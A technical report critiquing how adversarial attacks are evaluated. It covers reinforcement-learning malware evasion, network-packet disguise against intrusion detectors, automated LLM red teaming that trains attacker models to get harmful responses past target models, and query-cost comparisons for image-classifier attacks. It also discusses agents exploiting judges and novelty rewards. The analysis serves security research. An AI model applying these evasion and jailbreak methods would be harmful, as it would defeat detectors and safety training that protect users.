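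The agent succeeded more often than random choice in all four collections, but the largest difference was about six files out of 200. Overall, the success rate was roughly 16.3% for the agent and 14.8% for random choice. If the two are treated as independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +5 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that learning raised the success rate. Learning may have made the attacks shorter, because the agent's successes took fewer changes in three of the collections (for adware, a median of 1.5 against 2.5). A success rate measured with a budget of ten changes does not reflect that advantage.

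Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-Malware*, ran the same tool on 5,000 other files and also found its success rate almost identical with and without reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the way the attack is framed as a reinforcement learning problem. When a series of changes succeeds, the agent assigns credit to all of them, although usually only one or two caused the success. The order of the changes also rarely matters, so planning ahead gives the agent little advantage.

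Their alternative is a bandit, which has no state. Each option pairs a type of change with specific content, and the attack keeps a Beta distribution for how likely that option is to work. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 1, and its mean is a/(a + b). At each turn, the attack draws a random value from every option's distribution and uses the option with the highest value, a method called Thompson sampling. The value for an untried option can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so the attack sometimes tries it. Values for an option with a = 9 and b = 3 average 0.75 and rarely fall below 0.5.

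After a success, the attack removes the changes one at a time and queries the detector again. An option gains a point on a only if it turns out to be necessary, and a failed attempt adds a point to b. The attack on a file ends when it produces an evasive version that still works or runs out of attempts. The extra queries for removing changes don't count towards that limit in the published algorithm. The options and their scores carry over to later files, so the attack keeps learning, as AutoAttacker does with images.

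The bandit evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, with 97.7% of the files, and EMBER, a detector built from decision trees, with 74.4%. Against both, it clearly beat random choice from the same set of actions, so learning contributed. Against three commercial antivirus programs, its advantage over random choice was 8% to 9% on two and close to zero on the third.

### Does the file still run?

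Anderson and colleagues assumed that their changes preserved function by design. When they inspected ten evasive files, only eight ran properly, and they reported this openly as a shortcoming. The correction to the success rate is simple:

rate of working evasions = reported rate × share of successes that still work.

A share of 80% would reduce the 24% for VirusShare to 19%. But ten files are too few to estimate the share precisely, since the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%.

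Song and colleagues tested individual changes on 50 malware samples in a sandbox, a sealed environment that records what a program does. With the 2018 tool, 93 of 253 altered files (37%) behaved as before. With their own rebuilt menu of changes, 217 of 225 (96%) did. Applying the 37% to the VirusShare result gives a success rate of about 9%, which is probably too low because the type of change that dominated the VirusShare successes was not among the seven they tested. Three of those seven each left exactly 11 of 47 files intact, which suggests that the file-rewriting software caused the damage regardless of the change. Song and colleagues also suspect the software.

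Broken files can also distort the training. The 2018 agent earns 10 points for any file that evades detection, even if the file no longer works. If damaging files makes them look harmless, the agent learns to damage them, and its evasive files will be less likely to work than its altered files in general. Researchers therefore need to test the evasive files specifically. MAB-Malware checks the behaviour of each one and returns the original to the queue if that behaviour has changed.

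Some later work avoids editing files. In AutoRobust, an environment described in *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a sandbox's report of what a program did. The edits have to keep the report plausible, but a success shows only that the detector would accept the report. Someone would still have to produce a program that behaves as the edited report describes.

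### Network packets

A network intrusion detection system inspects traffic and flags likely attacks. *Deep PackGen* (Hore, Shah and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to alter malicious packets, the small units in which computers send data, until a machine-learning detector labels them benign. The state is a packet's 1,525 byte values and its current label. Each action makes one change from a fixed list of changes that the researchers, partly on the advice of security staff, judged would not break the packet. The agent alters only packets the attacker sends, since the attacker does not control the replies.

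The agent trains against three classifiers that the researchers built as stand-ins for the real detector. The reward is 200 for each classifier fooled, or −2 if the packet fools none. An episode ends when the packet fools all three or after 30 steps. The researchers then test the trained policy on other detectors, so this is a transfer attack as well as a trained-policy attack.

Taken literally, this reward gives an agent more for stalling than for finishing. Fooling all three classifiers earns 600 and ends the episode. An agent that fools just one and keeps the packet that way earns 200 at every step, which adds up to about 1,000 over 30 steps with the paper's discount factor of 0.8. Hore and colleagues don't report whether their agents stalled, but if the agents did, the success rates understate what the attack could achieve. Readers can spot this problem because the paper describes the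 decision process in enough detail, which many papers don't do. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that 39 left some part of the process unclear, most often the state.

The average success rate was 66.4% across five types of attack and five detectors, with individual results from 16% to nearly 100%. It was 39.8% on a second dataset, with detectors trained on that dataset's traffic. The second dataset had no port-scan packets, which had been among the easiest to disguise. Without them, the first average is 61.7%, so the drop between datasets is smaller in a fair comparison.

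Hore and colleagues enforce validity by restricting the actions and updating the fields that depend on each change. They set no limit on the size of the changes, and more than 45% of the successful packets had a distribution of byte values detectably different from the original's. To show that the packets remain usable, they display examples in Wireshark, a program that decodes captured traffic. This establishes that a packet is well formed, but not that the receiving machine would respond to it as before, or that an attack made of many such packets would still work. Their success rate rightly excludes packets that the detector missed from the start, but it does not account for packets that stopped working. If one in five of the successful packets no longer worked, the same share as in the small malware check, the success rate would fall from 66.4% to 53%.

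### Language models

Red teaming means searching for a system's failures before its users find them. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by training one language model to write questions that draw offensive replies from a chatbot. In the decision process, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the episode ends when the question is complete. The chatbot replies, and a classifier estimates the probability r that the reply is offensive. The reward is −log(1 − r), which is 0.7 for r = 0.5 and 4.6 for r = 0.99. A question without a question mark gets a reward of −3.

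A newer formulation treats the whole message as one action. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, gives the attacking model a harmful request from a public collection as its state. The attacker writes one message of up to 300 tokens, the target model responds, and a judge model decides whether the response fulfils the request. The reward is 1 or 0, and the episode ends there. For each request the attacker writes 16 messages, and the training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each one against its group:

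advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. The target model is also trained to refuse messages that worked.

The attacker's first message succeeded against the original target on at most 4% of 26 test requests before training and on 58% to 81% afterwards, depending on the run. During training, the attacker faced the updated target and a different set of requests, and its median success rate over the last three updates was about 40%.

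In both papers, the automated judge that supplies the reward also decides what counts as a success. Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased, and say that one with many false positives should only be used to pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm. Tava filters the attacker's messages by length and for refusals, but no person audited the judge's verdicts on the responses. A response that wrongly satisfies the judge is like the broken file, because it earns the full reward, and training makes such responses more common.

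| Attack | State | Action | Reward | End of episode | Check on validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 2,350 features of the file | Type of change | 10 if labelled benign, otherwise 0 | Success or ten changes | Ten files inspected, eight ran |
| Song and colleagues | None | Type of change with its content | Credit for necessary changes only | Working evasive file or attempt limit | Behaviour of evasive files |
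| Hore and colleagues | Packet bytes and label | Change from a fixed list | 200 per classifier fooled, −2 if none | All three fooled or 30 steps | Restricted actions, decoded examples |
| Perez and colleagues | Text so far | Next token | Rises with the classifier's probability of offence | Complete question | Question mark, same classifier |
| Tava | Harmful request | Whole message | 1 or 0 from a judge model | One message | Message filter, same judge |

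### One success, many times over

Perez and colleagues' trained model drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the same model without that training. But 78% of the trained model's questions contained the same word, because training had led it to repeat one kind of question that worked. The untrained model wrote 500,000 questions, more than 18,000 of which drew offensive replies. A developer who wants to know the different ways a chatbot can fail may learn more from the untrained model, despite its lower success rate.

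The formula for the slope shows how this happens. Suppose attacks A and B always succeed, everything else fails, and the untrained agent chooses A 10% of the time and B 1%. The expected reward J is 0.11, so the slope is 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.089 for A and only 0.0089 for B. Training reinforces A ten times as strongly, although both earn the same reward. Once the agent almost always chooses A, J is close to 1 and the slopes are close to zero, so further training barely raises the probability of B.

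Perez and colleagues counter this by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far the agent's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. The result with the repeated word came from the lowest penalty weight they tried, 0.3. At 0.4, the questions were about as varied and successful as those of paid human testers.

Tava measured the loss of variety directly. It used an embedding model to turn each message into a list of numbers, with similar messages getting similar lists, and calculated the average distance between messages written for the same request. By the final check, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39% in the three runs. Part of the fall occurred because the messages got longer, and long messages tend to be closer together. Among messages of similar length, the distance fell by 28% to 32%.

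Even the smaller figure may overstate the loss of useful variety, because the measure includes failed messages. Only about 3% of the untrained attacker's messages succeeded, so some of the lost variety was among failures. Tava also had a program sort the successful messages into seven families. The largest family made up 65% of the successes before training and a different family made up 63% in the last three updates. By this coarse measure, the successes were about as concentrated as before. However, there were only 20 successes before training, and one run ended with 79% in a single family.

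The usual remedy is to pay the agent for variety as well:

reward = success + λ · novelty,

where λ sets how much novelty is worth. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, took the idea from curiosity-driven exploration, in which an agent earns rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, describes their novelty rewards as covering both meaning and wording, the latter through short runs of consecutive words. Hong and colleagues report a wider range of test cases than earlier methods, with no loss of effectiveness. An ablation in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) supports the general approach. Without a reward for differences within each batch of prompts, the attacking model collapsed onto a very narrow set, and one sampled prompt was little more than two words repeated.

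*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates variety in the attacker's goals from variety in its methods. A language model first generates many different goals, each with its own rules for grading success. The attacker then earns rewards for attacks that differ from its past attempts. The separate rules also make the validity condition more exact, because the judge checks whether a response achieves a particular goal, while a general classifier checks only whether it is offensive.

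An agent can exploit a novelty reward just as it can exploit a judge. Tava found that the embeddings of short messages are further apart than those of long ones even before training, so an agent rewarded for that distance could raise its reward somewhat by writing less. A large λ, the weight on novelty, makes the agent give up some successes for variety, so a lower success rate may reflect the researchers' choice of λ rather than a stronger target model.

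## How should queries and distortion be counted when attacks are compared?

An attack on an image classifier can succeed more often by changing the image more or sending more queries. Domico et al. and Krone et al. both compare their attacks with Square Attack, the random-search baseline, and publish average query counts alongside success rates. Neither paper gives the number of queries per success or a break-even point, so this report calculates both from the published numbers.

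### More success with more distortion

Domico and colleagues claim 17% more success than Square Attack with 31% fewer queries. These numbers match one of their comparisons, on a VGG-16 classifier of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). Min Norm succeeded on 65% of the images with an average of 186 queries, and Square Attack on 48% with an average of 273. The 31% is a relative reduction, but the 17% is a difference in percentage points, equivalent to a relative gain of about 35%.

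The average l₂ distortion in that comparison was 0.42 for Min Norm and 0.30 for Square Attack, so Min Norm's changes were 40% larger on average. The Min Norm agent has no fixed budget and can keep enlarging a perturbation until the label changes, while Square Attack has to stay within its limit. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which attack searches better.

Max Loss allows a fairer test because it enforces a distortion budget of 0.3. At matched distortion, it beat Square Attack in four of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, by about three percentage points on average. This is some evidence for the trained policy, but the advantage is much smaller than the headline claim suggests.

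Attacks can be matched on their distortion budget or on the average distortion they actually use, and the two can differ. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Domico and colleagues gave Max Loss a budget of 0.5 and ran Square Attack with budgets of 0.4 and 0.45. Square Attack's average distortion was 0.425, the midpoint of its two budgets, which suggests that it used the whole budget on nearly every image. Max Loss averaged only about 0.37 because it starts from the original image, takes small steps and stops at the first wrong label. Max Loss succeeded on 75% of the images, compared with 69.1% for Square Attack.

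Max Loss performed better with lower average distortion, but its distortion budget was up to 25% larger, and it could use the extra budget on the images that needed it. Matching budgets is better than matching averages when comparing how often attacks succeed within a limit, because the limit matters most on the hard images. An average doesn't show what the limit would have to be. An average of 0.42 could come from perturbations that all have a length near 0.42, or from half at 0.20 and half at 0.64.

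With results for each image, researchers could count only the Min Norm successes with a distortion of at most 0.30 and compare that share with Square Attack's 48%. This would be a little unfair to Min Norm, which was not required to stay below 0.30. Rerunning Square Attack at several larger distortion budgets would show how much of the 17-point gap comes from the extra distortion.

### What the failures cost

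Both papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only. This is common practice, since a failed attack has no number of queries at which it succeeded. But an attack that fails on every difficult image will have a low average, because only the easy images count towards it.

On CIFAR-10 with a ViT-B/16 classifier, Min Norm averaged 148 queries and succeeded on 17% of the images, while Square Attack averaged 344 and succeeded on 31%. Suppose another attack fooled the same 17 images out of 100 as Min Norm, with the same number of queries on each, and also fooled 14 harder images with 582 queries each. It would have the same success rate and average as Square Attack. These figures are therefore consistent with Square Attack never needing more queries than Min Norm on any image.

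A better measure divides all the queries by the number of successes. Let p be the success rate, a the average number of queries over successes, and L the query limit. Attacking N images gives pN successes at a queries each and (1 − p)N failures at L queries each, so

cost per success = [p · a + (1 − p) · L] / p = a + L · (1 − p)/p.

The last term is the number of queries used on failures per success. For example, an attack that succeeds on one image in five has four failures per success and uses L queries on each failure.

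Domico and colleagues don't give the value of L in their experiments. With an assumed limit of 1,000 queries for both attacks, the costs are as follows:

| Target model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries over successes | Calculated queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, SVHN | Min Norm | 65% | 186 | about 720 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | Square Attack | 48% | 273 | about 1,360 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | Min Norm | 17% | 148 | about 5,030 |
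| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 31% | 344 | about 2,570 |

On the ViT, counting the failures reverses the ranking, and this doesn't depend on the choice of 1,000. The two attacks' query counts are equal at a limit of about 74 queries, and Square Attack needs fewer at any higher limit. The real limit must have been at least 344, because an average can't exceed the largest value allowed. On VGG-16, Min Norm's advantage grows when failures count, although it still benefits from the larger distortion.

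Krone and colleagues state their limit of 10,000 queries, so it does not have to be assumed. They compare RIBA, their per-input attack, with Square Attack and with SimBA, which tries adding or subtracting one randomly chosen direction at a time. The calculation assumes that every failed attack used all the queries it was allowed.

| Target model | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Calculated queries per success |
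|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 | 252 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 | 147 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 | 107 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 3,359 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 261 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 320 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 | 3,592 |
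| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 | 214 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 | 311 |

Including failed attacks in the mean query count changes it little when nearly every attack succeeds. It matters for SimBA, whose published means are 1,154 queries on the ViT and 1,567 on Inception-v3. The ViT appears easier to attack from those means, but it is slightly harder once failures are included.

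Counting the queries used in failed attacks makes the largest difference on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, using a mean of 1,117 queries on each of those 18. The 82 failures used another 820,000 queries, so RIBA used about 46,700 queries per success overall.

### The mean and the median can disagree

Krone and colleagues correctly report in their abstract that RIBA's median query count on the ViT is 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, at 79 against 102. But RIBA's mean is 52% higher, at 311 against 204. RIBA needs fewer queries on a typical image and very many on a minority of images. Krone and colleagues acknowledge in their results that RIBA doesn't match Square Attack's average on ImageNet, although the abstract gives only the median.

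For an attacker who pays for each query and attacks many images, the mean matters most, because multiplying it by the number of images gives the total number of queries to pay for. The median is more useful for judging how many queries a typical attack takes. On the ViT, an attacker comparing means would choose Square Attack, while one comparing medians would choose RIBA.

On Inception-v3, Square Attack has a lower median query count than RIBA, 31 against 66, but the means are close. Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's fast start to an initialisation designed for convolutional networks such as Inception-v3. To compare the attacks later in the search, they look at the 5% of images that were hardest to attack. RIBA averaged 2,069 queries on these and Square Attack 2,779, which they take as evidence that RIBA is better on difficult images.

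These averages leave out the failures, which are presumably the most difficult images. RIBA failed on eight of the 1,000 images and Square Attack on four. The hardest 5% of the successes is about 50 images for each attack. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries and adding the queries for those 50 images gives a total of roughly 183,000 for RIBA and 179,000 for Square Attack. RIBA may still be better on images that are hard but possible to attack within the limit, but the two attacks use almost the same number of queries over all the difficult images.

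### Success at every query budget

Plotting success rate against query budget avoids much of the trouble with averages. The curve S(B) gives the share of images on which an attack succeeds within B queries. The success rate in a results table is S(L), where L is the query limit, and the median query count over successes is the budget at which the curve reaches half of S(L).

The curve also contains the average. An attack sends query number B + 1 only if it has not succeeded within the first B queries, which is the case for a share 1 − S(B) of the images. Adding up these shares gives the average number of queries per image, with each failure counted as L:

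average per image = [1 − S(0)] + [1 − S(1)] + … + [1 − S(L − 1)].

On a graph, this is the area above the curve, up to the 100% line. Dividing it by S(L) gives the cost per success.

Plotting success rate against query budget usually takes no further experiments. If an attack stops at its first success, a run with a limit of 10,000 queries also shows what would have happened with a limit of 500. But an attack that plans its search around the limit needs a separate run for each budget.

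If one attack's curve lies above the other's at every query limit, that attack is better for those images and that distortion budget. Krone and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where RIBA had a higher success rate than Square Attack at every limit they plotted. On Inception-v3, the curves cross, with Square Attack ahead at small query budgets and RIBA overtaking it on the harder images. They must cross again, because Square Attack is ahead at 10,000 queries, but its lead there is only four images in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

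The query budget matters more in an example from Suya and colleagues. They ran targeted attacks on a classifier that returned only the score of its top class, with up to 100,000 queries per image. They adapted Square Attack to this setting and compared it with SignFlip, which uses only the label. At 10,000 queries, their adaptation had a success rate of over 30%, compared with about 20% for SignFlip, but SignFlip did better over most of the range. Someone who saw only the results at 10,000 queries would conclude that the extra score helps, but could conclude the opposite if the limit were much higher.

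The curve can also help an attacker decide when to stop querying an image. On Inception-v3, Square Attack reaches half of its successes within 31 queries. An attacker who stopped there on each of 1,000 images would use at most 31,000 queries and fool about 498 images, or no more than 62 queries per success. With the full limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack uses 261 per success. For RIBA, stopping at 66 queries gives at most 133 queries per success, compared with 320.

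Moving on to another image helps only an attacker who doesn't care which images fool the classifier. For someone who has to get one particular photograph past it, the success rate at a large query budget is the better guide. The number of queries per success in a table depends on the limit the researchers set for each image, and an attack that needs many queries per success at one limit can need few at another.

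### The queries used in training

RIBA's query counts include every query used for learning, even those for the five random perturbations at the start. For Max Loss and Min Norm, the comparison with Square Attack counts only the queries sent after training, although each training step also queries the target model once.

Suppose training takes T queries, and afterwards the trained attack costs c queries per success while the baseline costs b. After n successes, the trained attack has cost c + T/n queries for each of them. It breaks even when

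n = T / (b − c).

If b is smaller than c, the attack never makes up for the queries used in training. This is the case for Min Norm on the CIFAR-10 ViT, where each success takes more queries than with Square Attack, even before training queries are counted.

Domico and colleagues report 1,200 policy updates but don't publish T. Calculating T requires the rollout length, which is the number of steps the agent takes between updates. The supplement to the revised paper lists other training settings but not this one. The first version names the software library, Stable Baselines3, and *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* sets the default rollout length to 2,048 steps for each copy of the environment.

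With the default rollout length, a single environment and one rollout per update, training takes 1,200 × 2,048 queries, or about 2.46 million. In the VGG-16 comparison behind the headline claim, Min Norm saves about 632 queries per success if the limit is 1,000. It would need about 3,900 successes to make up for the training queries, which means attacking roughly 6,000 images.

This estimate could be far too high or far too low. Stable Baselines3 counts each pass over the collected data as an update, and by default it makes ten passes per rollout. If the 1,200 comes from that counter, there were only 120 rollouts, and about 390 successes would be enough to offset the training queries. But the appendix to the first version lists 4,096 steps in each of 32 environments, or 131,072 queries per rollout. With 1,200 rollouts of that size, training would take 157 million queries, and offsetting them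 would take about 249,000 successes. With such a wide plausible range, the published results can't establish whether the attack saves more queries than its training uses.

If an attacker keeps using the trained agent, the training queries can reasonably be spread over every later success. Training that takes 2.46 million queries adds 246 queries to each of 10,000 successes, but only about 25 to each of 100,000. Some attacks also succeed during training. Domico and colleagues describe attacking while the agent trains as one of two ways to use their method, and those queries aren't wasted if the attacker wants those images fooled anyway.

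The first version of their paper tests this more directly than the revised one. It compares the attacks over a stream of 5,000 images while the agents are still learning. In the first 100 episodes, the two reinforcement-learning attacks averaged 65.6% success with a median of 1,279 queries, worse than Square Attack's 69.1% success and median of 784 queries. In the last 100 episodes, they reached 82.2% success with a median of 831 queries.

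Domico and colleagues summarise this as 13.1% more success than Square Attack, but that is the difference at the end of the stream, and an attacker would care about the whole stream. If the success rate had risen in a straight line, it would have averaged 73.9%, less than five points above Square Attack. The real average depends on how quickly the agents improved, and it would be higher if most of the gain came early. In that experiment, practice made the agents succeed more often, but even at the end their median number of queries per success was still above Square Attack's.

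Training a policy on a substitute model would avoid the training queries to the real target if the policy carried over to it, but an attacker who has a substitute can also use it to improve Square Attack. Using four substitute models, Suya and colleagues generated images that fooled the substitutes, submitted those to the target, and then ran ordinary Square Attack on the images that had not worked. The average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, with 100% success both times. ODS-RGF, a published attack that also uses substitutes, needed 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7%. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF compared it with Square Attack without substitutes, which made it look like an improvement. A policy trained on a substitute would have to beat the combined attack, which is much harder than beating Square Attack alone.

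### Time on the attacker's own computer

Query counts leave out the computation that an attacker does between queries. This omission can be large, as in transfer attacks, which do nearly all their work on a substitute model.

Suya and colleagues object to comparing these attacks at equal numbers of optimisation steps. To test their objection, they also ran 11 of the attacks for 30 minutes per batch of images. In targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201 classifier, MIDI-FGSM was slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but it ran almost twice as fast and was ahead after the same amount of time. When it ran for long enough, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack, Admix-FGSM. Stopping every attack at 40 steps would therefore have made MIDI-FGSM look weak.

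Running an attack for longer doesn't always raise its success rate. Against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the success rate of another attack, SMIMI-FGSM, peaked after about ten steps, although the attack kept making progress on the substitute model. The attacker can't detect that peak without querying the target, so a comparison at equal times also needs a rule for when each attack stops.

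For attacks that query the target, Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local running time as well as query counts. This would be useful for RIBA, because it performs roughly 16,000 network updates per CIFAR-10 image but saves only 40 queries on average compared with Square Attack, which needs little local computation.

Krone and colleagues report no running times, but their settings allow a rough calculation. If the attacker sends queries one at a time and Square Attack's computation takes no time, RIBA finishes sooner only when a query takes more than about 400 times (16,000/40) as long as an update. With updates of one millisecond, the target model would have to take more than 0.4 seconds to answer. An online service might be that slow, but a small classifier on the attacker's own machine would not be. On the ImageNet ViT, RIBA needs more queries on average, so it would take longer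 however fast the model answers. Sending queries in batches would reduce the waiting time and could change these results.

Running time depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Suya and colleagues accept this drawback and say that counting operations has its own merits and limitations. A query count is the same on any machine. Whether running time or query count matters more depends on the attacker's access to the target model. An attacker who pays for each request may gladly accept an extra minute of computation to save 40 queries, while one who can query the model freely only needs to consider time.

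## Why does the same attack score differently across models and datasets?

Researchers often compare new attacks with Square Attack, but its reported success rate varies widely between papers. On CIFAR-10, Krone and colleagues report 100% and Domico and colleagues report 53%. Both groups attacked a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and counted any wrong label as a success. Their experiments differ in almost every other setting, so the gap does not necessarily mean that one group ran the attack badly.

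| Setting | Krone and colleagues | Domico and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 53% |
| Target model | ResNet-18, 94.98% accurate | ResNet-50, 97.1% accurate |
| Distortion budget | 8/255 for each colour value (l∞) | Total length of 0.30 (l₂) |
| Query limit | 10,000 | Not given |
| Test images | 9,498, all correctly labelled before the attack | 5,000, with no stated filter for correct labels |
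| Average queries over successes | 147 | 335 |

### What could explain a gap of 47 points

The distortion budget is the most likely cause. Moving all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a perturbation of l₂ length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, nearly six times the 0.30 that Domico and colleagues allowed. Spread evenly over the picture, a length of 0.30 moves each colour value by about 1.4/255.

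The two budgets cannot be converted exactly, because an l₂ budget of 0.30 permits a change of 0.30 to a single colour value, which the l∞ budget does not allow. They also require different versions of the attack, as Mahmood and Rathbun describe. The l∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, then changes square regions. It moves colour values to the limit, so its perturbations are close to the maximum l₂ length of 1.74. The l₂ version starts from a grid of squares, then adds pairs of squares with opposite signs, each strongest at its centre.

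A lower query limit could explain part of the gap but not all of it. Domico and colleagues' limit was at least 350 queries, because Square Attack's successes against another of their CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 350. Krone and colleagues' average was 147, so at most 42% of their images could have needed more than 350 queries (0.42 × 350 = 147). The attack would therefore have succeeded on at least 58% of their images with a limit of 350, and on at least 85% with a limit of 1,000.

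The choice of classifier could matter much more. Domico and colleagues report that Square Attack's success rate was 61% on VGG-16 and 31% on ViT-B/16, with the same dataset and l₂ budget. Neither group tested the other's classifier or budget, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Running Square Attack on the ResNet-18 with an l₂ budget of 0.30 would show how much of the gap between the groups' results comes from the difference in budget.

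### Three ways to count the same run

The two papers may also use different denominators. Krone and colleagues exclude images that the classifier already gets wrong, while Domico and colleagues seem to count them as successes, since they mention success at zero distortion. They were describing their own agent, but they presumably scored Square Attack the same way.

Converting between the two rates requires only the classifier's accuracy a. Let r be the success rate over correctly labelled images, and R the rate over all images when existing mistakes count as successes. Then

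R = (1 − a) + a · r  and  r = (R − (1 − a)) / a.

For the ResNet-50, a is 0.971 and R is 0.53, so r is (0.53 − 0.029)/0.971, or about 51.6%. The choice of denominator therefore changes the success rate by little more than one point, and correcting for it slightly widens the gap.

When classifiers make many mistakes, the choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one classifier is 80% accurate and an attack fools it on 35% of the images it classified correctly, while a second is 60% accurate and the attack fools it on only 16% of those images. If the success rate is instead calculated over all images, with existing mistakes counted as successes, it becomes 48% for the first and 49.6% for the second, which makes the second look slightly easier to attack.

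*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines success differently, counting any attack that changes the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. For example, an attack succeeds if it changes the label on a picture of a dog from "wolf" to "dog". An attack that does nothing scores zero, as it should, but the rate depends partly on how easily the classifier's mistaken labels change. If the attack also changed half of the second classifier's mistaken labels, its rate would be 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 50%, or 29.6%. The same run can thus yield 16%, 29.6% or 49.6%, depending on the definition of success.

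### Architecture and image size

Mahmood and Rathbun's survey, which compiles published results without rerunning the attacks, gives an early indication of how much the classifier's architecture matters. Five of the attacks had results on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, with the same l∞ budget of 0.05. Each row below comes from a single paper, so comparing the two classifiers within a row is fairer than comparing attacks across rows.

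| Attack | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, Inception-v3 | Average queries, ResNet-50 | Average queries, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 99.7% | 73 | 197 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 98.9% | 574 | 748 |
| P-RGF | 99.6% | 97.3% | 388 | 812 |
| PPBA | 96.6% | 67.9% | 481 | 1,026 |
| HSJA | 19.9% | 23.7% | 750 | 652 |

Four of the five attacks had lower success rates on Inception-v3 than on the other classifier, with drops ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Square Attack to 28.7 for PPBA. HSJA's success rate was slightly higher on Inception-v3, so no single correction for architecture would fit all five. Square Attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on both classifiers, so its success rates reflect little of the difference between them, but it needed 2.7 times as many queries on Inception-v3.

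Some of the difference may come from image size, because the same perturbation budget sets a different limit for images of different sizes. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, while ResNet-50 usually takes 224 × 224. An l₂ budget of 5, which several papers in the survey use, allows an average change of about 3.3/255 per colour value on the smaller image and 2.5/255 on the larger one. An l∞ budget keeps the limit on each value the same, but the total length of the perturbation can grow with the image.

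Image size can also affect the attack itself. On ImageNet, Krone and colleagues calculate RIBA's perturbation at 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge it to save computation. For Inception-v3, repeating the perturbation to fill 64 × 64 pixels before enlarging it worked better in their tests. They tuned every other setting only on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so RIBA's weaker results on ImageNet may partly reflect settings chosen for a different target.

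Success rates can differ even when two papers list the same settings. The survey contains two results for QEBA-S, an attack that uses only labels, both for targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with the same distortion budget and 10,000 queries. QEBA-S's own paper reports 74%, while a later paper about a rival attack reports 82%. The two groups may have used different images or different trained weights, which the survey's table doesn't list.

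The problem is worse for DaST, a transfer attack that trains its own substitute model. The survey describes its four untargeted results on handwritten digits identically, but they range from 29.18% to 96.36%. All four satisfy the same conditions in Mahmood and Rathbun's framework and still aren't comparable, presumably because they come from different substitute models or different methods of attacking those models.

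### A change of dataset can change the winner

With the same l₂ budget of 0.30, Square Attack and Domico and colleagues' trained Max Loss agent had these success rates on CIFAR-10 and SVHN:

| Dataset | Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 53% | 61% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Max Loss | 59% | 64% | 28% |
| SVHN | Square Attack | 48% | 48% | 29% |
| SVHN | Max Loss | 45% | 60% | 32% |

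Square Attack's success rate against VGG-16 falls by 13 points from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, but its rate against ViT-B/16 falls by only two. Which attack does better also depends on the dataset. Against ResNet-50, Max Loss leads by six points on CIFAR-10 and trails by three on SVHN, while against ViT-B/16 it trails on CIFAR-10 and leads on SVHN. Researchers who tested only one dataset and one architecture could have unknowingly determined which attack came out ahead by choosing that combination.

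Each dataset has its own classifiers, so these differences can't come from the images alone. Domico and colleagues took models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. A "dataset effect" in a results table therefore includes the effect of whatever the classifier learned during fine-tuning.

ViT-B/16 is the hardest target in this table, but in experiments by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack fools an ImageNet ViT-B/16 on 99.9% of images. Their perturbation budget of 0.05 per colour value was large enough for Square Attack to succeed on almost every image, whatever the architecture. Neither paper shows that vision transformers in general are easy or hard to attack.

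### Targets trained to resist attacks

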